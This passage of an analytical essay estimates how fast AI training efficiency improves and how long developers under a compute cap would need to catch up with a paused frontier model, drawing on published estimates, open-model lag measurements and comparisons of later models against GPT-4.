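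Double counting can also inflate developers' own estimates. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, and Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record that recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, although from the outside it simply has more compute. Byrnes doesn't know that Amodei counted this way. It is his best explanation for a number he finds implausible, since 4× a year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000×.

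Another category is methods for handling long passages of text, which the original Transformer needed too much memory to process practically. Later designs reduced the memory needed with little loss of quality. Byrnes thinks these methods are probably very important but couldn't put a number on them. He also leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training because their effects are hard to express as efficiency gains. Another reader objected that they can be, because a much smaller model with such training can match a larger one without it. The objection is right for a follower trying to match a paused model's benchmark scores, and 30% a year is too low in that case.

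As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. Training nanochat costs $73, for three hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. This is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes points out that better learning algorithms may account for only 5× of this, with 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from optimisation for particular chips and 8× from better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on far more carefully selected educational material.

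Only the algorithms and the data would help under a cap counted in FLOP. In his breakdown, their gains multiply to 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. But he picked plausible values for the factors, rather than measuring them, to see whether his account could fit the total. He also says he has never trained a language model.

### Better data as the main source of gains

Data is the largest factor in that split, and some researchers think it explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3, a recent Chinese model family, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. In his view, the two have practically the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice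 questions of the kinds that people test models on. He expects Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures.

Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Those developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and commission copies of popular websites in which models can practise tasks. He writes from experience and offers little detailed evidence.

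If he is right, the smallest figures above understate what a capped developer can do, because better data improves a model without adding operations to its training run. But data may spread more slowly than algorithms. Anyone can copy a published training method for free, while a follower has to buy expert-written data, generate its own, or distill it from a stronger model.

Millidge suggested a test that would train old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar one in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had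 cut the compute needed for a given score by 12× over the period, and better model recipes by 3.7×.

When Patel and Han made both changes together, going from the 2019 versions to the 2025 ones, they measured a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so the separate savings overstate the combined one, as they did with the parts of the Transformer.

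The table shows what these estimates would mean for the 500-fold gap, with durations calculated from the formula. None of the estimates properly covers post-training.

| What the estimate counts | Yearly factor | Time to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms other than the two scale-dependent ones, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 72 years |
| Core learning algorithm beyond the Transformer, since 2018 | 1.3× | 24 years |
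| Public data and model recipes together, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 14 years |
| Algorithms and data in nanochat, against GPT-2 | 1.7× | 12 years |
| All measured algorithms with runs held at 10^18 FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9× | 10 years |

### How far the low estimates hold up

The extrapolation is an obvious weakness. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and Transformers with up to 10^18, then extended the curves to 10^23, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Their sensitivity analysis starts from a total gain of 3,360× for 2023, lower than the 6,930× in the main text. Changing the difference between the two curves' exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curves must match the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. The researchers also concede that someone might find better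 settings for the LSTM, which would narrow its disadvantage.

This matters less for a capped developer today than it seems to. In every variant tested, the two scale-dependent innovations still made up most of the gain. A capped developer would already have the Transformer and wouldn't start from an LSTM, so how much the remaining improvements add each year matters more than whether the Transformer brought 800× or 80×.

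That remainder also covers only the period up to mid-2023. One of the paper's co-authors replied to critics that reinforcement learning, the Muon optimizer and long-context methods are important but came outside that period. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't show much benefit from methods designed for long text. Most importantly, they measured loss on a single web dataset and never varied the training data. For the effect of data, Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier studies, one of which claims a 10× gain for its own dataset but puts most common web datasets within about 3× of one another.

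Patel and Han did vary the data, but most of their datasets are different selections from the same crawl of the web. They tested neither synthetic data nor the expert-written material that developers now spend heavily on, and they expect that benchmarks in coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. Their figure could also be too high at the size of a real capped run. Small models have little room to store what they learn, so careful selection helps them a lot, whereas large models can benefit from more text even if it is worse. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute, but using no filter was best with enough compute.

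A comparison of much larger models gives a higher rate. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI estimates the rate from this comparison at 2× to 5× a year, which would close the 500-fold gap in about four to nine years. The estimate rests on one pair of models and one test, but it is closer to a capped developer's situation than experiments on models with a few million parameters.

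Recent progress is even harder to explain with the scale-dependent account. If most progress came from larger training runs, it should have slowed when runs stopped growing much. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely reason. This is about the closest anyone has come to observing a compute cap in practice, although the leading developers still had plenty of compute for experiments and for letting their models reason at length.

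Scale-dependence is also a better objection to the 3× figure than to Scher's. The 3× came from a statistical model that used one rate of progress for models of very different sizes, so it could include gains that came from larger runs rather than new discoveries. Scher found that later models reached the same score with less compute, which larger runs can't explain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction can't explain it either, because both were public before GPT-4, the first model on his longest lines. Something else must have lowered the requirement, such as better data, distillation, post-training or tuning for the benchmarks. These improve test scores much more than they improve general text prediction, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. A capped follower could therefore match the paused model's scores years before it could match its loss.

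## The view that followers come close but the larger budget keeps its lead

A falling compute requirement helps rich developers as well as poor ones. In the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho builds on this point and concludes that developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can probably narrow the gap several-fold but can't close it. The tenfold figure roughly fits the present market. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

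### Three ways to make up for less compute

A follower could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own. Ho asks whether each of these helps a developer with less compute more than one with more. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

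A follower could take the lead only by inventing faster, and Ho expects the leaders, if anything, to be the faster inventors. Small budgets do give developers some reasons to be inventive. A failed trial of an untested method costs less when the training run is small, so leaders may prefer methods they know will work. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory that long texts need and a form of reinforcement learning that uses fewer computing resources. But leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from scale-dependent innovations. They also pay better: on Ho's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer-based large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Ho acknowledges that those discoveries may not have required much compute,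 but he finds it telling that rich developers made them.

Followers can copy new methods quickly, because researchers gossip and change jobs, and because people are more willing to try something once they know it works. Academics who knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, built a rival within seven months. Their program scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

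R1 appears to show a tenfold saving, though one of the two figures compared is a guess. Ho still doubts that copying can generally make up for a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. The leaders also read the followers' papers and hire their researchers.

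Using the leaders' models gives followers a more one-sided advantage, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Ho thinks it might cut the compute followers need several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. The leaders could limit this advantage by keeping their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers.

His overall conclusion is tentative, because the evidence is limited and another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn it. The tenfold compute gap may not last either. Chinese developers could smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make enough of their own, though he doubts the gap will narrow much within two or three years. Leaders might also use more copies of their best models for research, which would increase their lead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

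### How far behind the followers are

If compute decides who leads, a roughly constant compute gap should produce a roughly constant lag. Ho thinks this has happened so far. Most measurements of the lag compare closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chinese developers with relatively little compute now make most of the best open-weight models, so this is a fair but imperfect substitute for comparing developers with more and less compute.

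Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it, and counted statistical ties as matches. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The average gap in scores was seven points.

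The average lag doesn't show the effect of compute. In mid-2024 the lag disappeared for a time when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Llama, the follower, had used more training compute, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP compared with about 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude, according to the same data.

A newer calculation by Epoch AI, covering January to May 2026, puts open models four months, or eight ECI points, behind closed ones. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model had to beat the closed one in only 5% of many resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Converting the eight points into time gives a similar lag of about seven months, because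 the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Public benchmarks probably also make the followers look closer than they are. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

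This is probably because open developers do more of the benchmark tuning that worried Shah. The testing itself may also explain part of the difference. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower scores. But Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that its own figure may therefore be too low.

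Other measurements suggest that followers are getting faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 and fell to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each of three periods, and found that the time halved from one period to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, while Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

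Their method suits the question of a pause because its target stays fixed. But the trend covers only three periods, and they chose the models and benchmarks themselves. A recent open model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their composite score, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

Estimates from autumn 2026 don't settle whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For specialised work, a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the lag at 4.4 months on long agentic tasks, while Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on cyber tasks.

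The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open models against a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index. Most were two to six months behind proprietary models when they came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, equalled the score of Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Anthropic released it. These lags are measured on the open model's release day, when they are smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the open frontier was by then 93 days behind.

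### Kimi K3 and the growth of the followers' own compute

None of these lags measures how long a capped follower would need, because today's followers don't train under a cap. They improve their methods and also enlarge their training runs, and the lag in months reflects both.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how the two combine. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), K3's predecessor from July 2025 had one trillion parameters, used 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3's larger parameter count doesn't by itself determine how much more compute its training took, since each token passes through only 16 of its 896 experts.

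Moonshot also estimated that changes to architecture, training and data gave K3 about 2.5× the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. The two models came out about a year apart. At 2.5× a year, closing the 500-fold gap in the worked example would take almost seven years. The estimate comes from a product announcement and may leave out much of what post-training adds. But it is a leading follower's own figure, and it is closer to the old 3× figure than to Scher's 16×.

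K3 came close to the leaders, though how close depends on the measure. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long texts or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The same analysis puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

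Interconnects presents K3 as evidence that Chinese developers can execute well on known methods with far fewer resources, and attributes little of K3's success to distillation. It also suggests that the leaders spend heavily on finding new research directions, while followers save money by pursuing known ones. If so, K3 weakens Ho's case that a tenfold disadvantage is too large to overcome. But K3 doesn't show that a follower could do the same without making its model bigger.

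Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training compute rose from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro in April 2026, nearly tripling in sixteen months. Moonshot almost doubled its compute between K2 and K2.5, in about half a year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out all of these runs.

DeepSeek's progress from May to December 2025 comes closer to a test of progress at constant compute. Between the May version of R1 and the December release of V3.2, training compute rose only from 4.0 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's ECI score rose from 142.2 to 146.5, a gain of about four points in six months, compared with about seven at the frontier's average pace. DeepSeek therefore improved at perhaps 60% of that pace with almost no extra compute, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the true share could be very different. DeepSeek had also gained nine points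 in the previous five months, mostly, it seems, by teaching its model to reason at length, a step that a developer can introduce only once.

### From a lag to a time under a pause

A lag also usually measures the time since the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Under a pause, the relevant measure is the time until the follower matches the leaders' best model, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same constant rate, but they can differ when the leader jumps ahead.

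In July 2026, the backward-looking gap between K3 and the American frontier was about five months, much shorter than the forward-looking gap. To estimate the latter, the analysis took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, as a fixed target and extended the trend of Chinese models to its estimated ECI score. The trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the model's announcement. Moonshot's and Zhipu AI's own trends reach it just under nine months after the announcement. All of these forecasts assume that the followers' compute keeps growing as before.

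A simple calculation removes that growth. Let L be the lag in years on some measure, a the factor by which the leaders' training compute grew each year, and g the yearly efficiency gain. During the lag, the leaders' effective compute grew by a factor of (a × g)^L. If the leaders then stop and the follower keeps its training compute constant, the follower has to make up this whole factor through efficiency alone:

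T = L × ln(a × g) / ln(g)

A cap that also cuts the follower's training compute by a factor of k adds ln(k)/ln(g) years. The table uses a = 5, the approximate growth rate of frontier training compute since 2020. It gives results for lags of four months, from Epoch AI's index, and nine months, from the private benchmarks. The last two columns assume the cap cuts the follower's training runs tenfold, roughly from the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 10^24 FLOP.

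| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | 4-month lag, compute held constant | 9-month lag, compute held constant | 4-month lag, compute cut tenfold | 9-month lag, compute cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20 months | 45 months | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 3× | 10 months | 22 months | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 10× | 7 months | 15 months | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 20× | 6 months | 14 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
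| 60× | 6 months | 13 months | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |

A four-month lag could mean a wait of half a year to seven years, depending on the cap and how fast efficiency improves. A cap at the followers' present size delays them by only months unless efficiency improves very slowly. Under a strict cap, most of the delay comes from the tenfold cut.

These times are shorter than those for the 500-fold gap, which were 5.7 years at 3× and 2.7 years at 10×. The earlier calculation compared raw compute and assumed that followers start with methods as good as the leader's. A lag in months already includes any efficiency advantage the followers have, which can be large. Grok 4, the model behind the 500-fold figure, scored 147.4 on the index in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than seven months later, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 1/86 as much training compute.

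Efficiency can't plausibly have improved 86-fold in that time. At 10× a year it would have improved about 3.6-fold, so when Grok 4 came out, followers could already have matched it with about a 24th of its compute. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which in the basic formula means s was far below 1. Using such an inefficient model as the paused frontier overstates how long followers would wait.

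Other features of the lag make the wait look too short. The calculation assumes that followers keep improving at their usual rate once the leaders stop releasing stronger models to learn from. It also counts only released models, and leaders often finish models months before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues give a delay of 218 days for GPT-4. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, according to scaling01. If the leaders pause with an unreleased model that is four months ahead of their public ones, a four-month lag between released models becomes an eight-month lag, and the figures in the first column of the table double.

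The growth rate a is uncertain too. If the leaders' training runs had hardly grown during the lag, a would be close to 1, and a follower with constant compute would need only as long as the lag itself. Epoch AI's observation that training compute grew little in 2025 makes this plausible. A lower a wouldn't change the time added by a tenfold cut.

### When the leader stands still

A pause changes the result of Ho's test because he was considering a race in which everyone keeps training. If the leader has stopped, only the follower uses a new method to train a stronger model, so a threefold gain in efficiency shrinks the gap to the paused model by a factor of three. The follower can close the gap by continuing to improve, even if it doesn't out-invent the leader.

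His objections to copying weaken for the same reason. The follower no longer falls further behind during a three-month training run, and the leaders can't benefit from borrowing back its methods while they aren't training. The follower can also take its time distilling the leaders' models, since those models aren't improving. Innovations that depend on scale remain a problem under a cap, as does the limited supply of things to copy if a pause leads the leaders to publish less or do less research.

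Ho's conclusion holds again if the leader stops only its large training runs and keeps improving its methods in private. Suppose that both sides become 10× more efficient each year and the pause lasts two years. A follower capped at 10^24 FLOP then has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a fifth of the paused model's. But the leader's methods have also improved 100-fold, so repeating its old run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give it 5 × 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. That is 500 times the follower's, the same lead as before the pause.

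The leader would need some months to finish that run, and some of its new methods might fail at full size because it couldn't test them at that size during the pause. The leader could also use the paused model to speed up its research, and it would have enough chips to run many more copies of that model than a follower could run of its own weaker one. Anthropic's delay of its next flagship in 2026 was a partial pause of this kind.

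Whether the restored lead matters depends on what the pause is for. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival could accept a follower reaching the paused frontier, provided its own developers could quickly move ahead again. If a government instead fears what anyone could do with a model that capable, the leader's private progress does not protect it. That progress may even help followers reach the frontier sooner, because the leader's discoveries can leak, as methods have before, and only the followers would be free to train with them during a pause.

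## How much training compute it takes to match GPT-4

The lags above compare two groups of developers that were both making progress, so a single old model is a steadier point of comparison. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, far ahead of other language models at the time, and other developers have since had more than three years to match it with less compute.

The starting figure, GPT-4's own training compute, is an outside estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and rates that estimate "likely", one step below "confident".

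### Models that reached its score with less

The table lists later models that nearly matched or surpassed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The compute estimates and scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving against GPT-4 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | Mar 2023 | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | 126.0 |
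| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Jun 2023 | 3 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – | 121.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 13 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.7× | 122.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 21× | 124.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 15 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7× | 125.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 18 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.7× | 129.4 |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 21 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 23× | 131.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6× | 133.1 |
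| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10× | 133.1 |

A match on this index has a specific meaning. The method behind it, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models match if they have the same C, even if they took different tests or did well on different ones. A test that is far too easy for a model does little to pin down its C, because the predicted score is close to 100% whatever the exact value.

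The date of the match depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V2 passed the June 2023 version after 14 months with about a twentieth of the compute. The March version scored four points higher, and among these models only Phi-4 passed it with that little compute, seven months after DeepSeek-V2. The difference between the two versions could be noise. The confidence interval for the March version runs from 121.5 to 134.0, which includes the score of every later model in the table.

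People also use the name GPT-4 for later models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, and the first GPT-4o scored 128.9 a month later. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-4o is at 1.77, while the frontier rose by 0.55 a year. Mistaking GPT-4o for the original GPT-4 raises the target by about four months of frontier progress. It also makes the compute comparison impossible, because there is no usable public estimate of GPT-4o's training compute.

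Smaller models have since improved further, although the evidence is less complete. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23, both less than a thirtieth of GPT-4's compute, but it gives no ECI score for either. It gives no compute estimate for Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, but that model's ECI score is 144.9, almost 19 points above GPT-4 and level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb, training it on even 50 trillion tokens of text would have taken about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning.

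### The fitted rate

GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used, so his line for scores of at least 20 approximates the training compute needed to match it. That compute falls 8.6× a year, or about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025.

This is one of Scher's steadier trend lines. When he left out one record-setting model at a time, the rate stayed between about 8× and 33× a year. But the rate depends on using GPT-4 as the starting point. When he used only compute estimates rated "confident", GPT-4 dropped out, the line began in July 2024, and the rate at the same score rose to 40× a year. Either progress sped up after mid-2024, or GPT-4 was efficient for its date and the models that start the shorter line were not.

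The rate depends on how a match is defined. The last row of the next table compares models before post-training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 at that stage scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists scores for later models, also at that stage, including 86.1% for Qwen2.5-72B and 87.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The rates in the last three rows are calculated here from release dates and compute estimates.

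| What counts as matching GPT-4 | Matching model | Months | Fall in compute | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 on the Artificial Analysis index | Line through eight models | 28 | 150× | 8.6× |
| ECI score of the June 2023 version | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 | 21× | 14× |
| ECI score of the March 2023 version | Phi-4 | 21 | 23× | 6× |
| MMLU before post-training | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 6× | 3× |

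The last three rates each rest on a single pair of models, and another model may have matched GPT-4 earlier or with less compute. They also depend on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If the true figure was half or double that estimate, the rate for Phi-4 would be 4× or 9× a year instead of 6×.

Still, the order of the rows makes sense. The slowest rate comes from the test that excludes post-training and measures broad knowledge, and that rate agrees with the old estimate of 3× a year for pre-training. The faster rates come from indices that also measure reasoning, coding and, on the Artificial Analysis index, tool use.

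None of these rates should be extrapolated far. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 8.6× a year from what GPT-4 itself used, it would reach about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the end of 2026. That is enough to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the text Qwen2.5 was trained on.

### A tenfold saving between two Qwen models

Scher checked his results against two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. When each came out, it had used close to the least training compute of any model with its ability. Alibaba published the models' sizes and the amount of text they were trained on, so anyone can redo the calculation.

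The Qwen Team trained all the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as for Qwen2.5. The "A3B" in the smaller model's name means it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The table applies the rule of thumb to these two models and three related models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
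| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B took a twelfth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. The ratio is 11 using Scher's own figures, which are 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, with an allowance for post-training, for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-30B-A3B clearly outscored Qwen2.5-72B with reasoning switched on, but Scher found the two very close before post-training.

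That near-tie shows that the tenfold saving was already there at the end of pre-training, so it can't come from the shift of compute from training to use that Shah objected to. Reasoning then put the new model ahead but made it more expensive to run. Scher estimates that running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost about $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one.

Most of the pre-training saving seems to come from switching to a mixture-of-experts design. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through 8 of 128 experts. The Qwen Team reports that its mixture-of-experts models match dense models that were trained on the same data and use five times as many parameters per token. It also reports that the dense Qwen3-32B performs about as well as Qwen2.5-72B. Those two models took nearly the same compute to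 train, since Qwen3-32B has less than half the parameters but was trained on twice as much text. So among dense models, half a year of better data and methods saved only about 10% of the training compute at equal overall performance.

That 10% probably understates the progress. The Qwen Team wanted small models that are cheap to run, and training a small model on so much text isn't the most efficient use of training compute. The new models also did better than the old ones in science, mathematics and coding. However, the switch to a mixture of experts is a one-time gain, which DeepSeek-V2 already had in May 2024. The twelvefold saving comes to about 60× when annualised, but another twelvefold saving in the next seven months is unlikely.

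The near-tie may also slightly overstate Qwen3-30B-A3B's performance. The Qwen Team claims comparable performance with a tenth of the active parameters, which would match the model with Qwen2.5-32B rather than the 72B model. On that comparison, it used about 5× less training compute.

Both figures exclude compute for the larger models that helped with training. The Qwen Team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3's training data. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the smaller Qwen3 models then learned from the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, both to reason at length and to answer directly. Part of this training was on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and learns from the large model's assessment of them. According to the Qwen Team, this method worked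 much better than reinforcement learning and used less compute.

A training compute cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed a developer to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, but neither of the teacher models it was distilled from. A capped developer could therefore have reproduced it only by getting a teacher model from elsewhere.

### What a matching score leaves out

The model at the far end of Scher's line is EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from July 2025. It has 1.2 billion parameters and scored at least 25 on the index, above GPT-4's 21.5. Even if its developers had trained it on as much text as the Qwen Team used, the training would have taken only 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of GPT-4's compute.

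This model probably can't do everything GPT-4 could. Its score more likely reflects particular weaknesses in GPT-4 that later training methods fix with little compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Its rating of 392 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, put it below the fifth percentile. Two years later, the Qwen Team reported a Codeforces rating of 2,056 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. On an index that averages ten benchmarks, a small model with reasoning training can gain enough on mathematics and code to offset lower scores elsewhere.

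A small model is most likely to fall short of GPT-4 on factual recall, because it remembers fewer obscure facts. GPT-4's exam results suggest that harder tests of facts show larger gaps between models. On sommelier theory tests, GPT-4 beat its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by 12 percentage points at the introductory level, 28 at the certified level and 31 at the advanced level. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that difference came from size.

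The Qwen models show a milder version of the same pattern. Before post-training, Qwen3-32B beat the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by six points on a set of coding tests but trailed it by two and a half on MMLU. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about a third of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters but beat it on 14 of 15 benchmarks, losing only on INCLUDE, a multilingual test.

OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to its models and asked people to choose between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers without telling them which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. On the bar exam, by contrast, GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 near the 10th. It seems that everyday requests often don't need the stronger model, so a follower could come close to GPT-4 in blind comparisons while remaining well behind it on difficult work.

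User preferences also depend more on post-training than exam results do. Training on human feedback made no difference to GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, although OpenAI says post-training made the model more factual and better behaved. A follower could therefore win over users with good post-training even if its model lacks much of what GPT-4 learned from its training text.

These small models can fairly be called "GPT-4 level" in mathematics and programming, where many of them are far better than GPT-4 was. On general exams, the label fits models trained with a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and perhaps with much less after post-training. An index score that matches GPT-4's is very weak evidence that a model has the same knowledge of obscure facts.

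### The same history as a test of a pause

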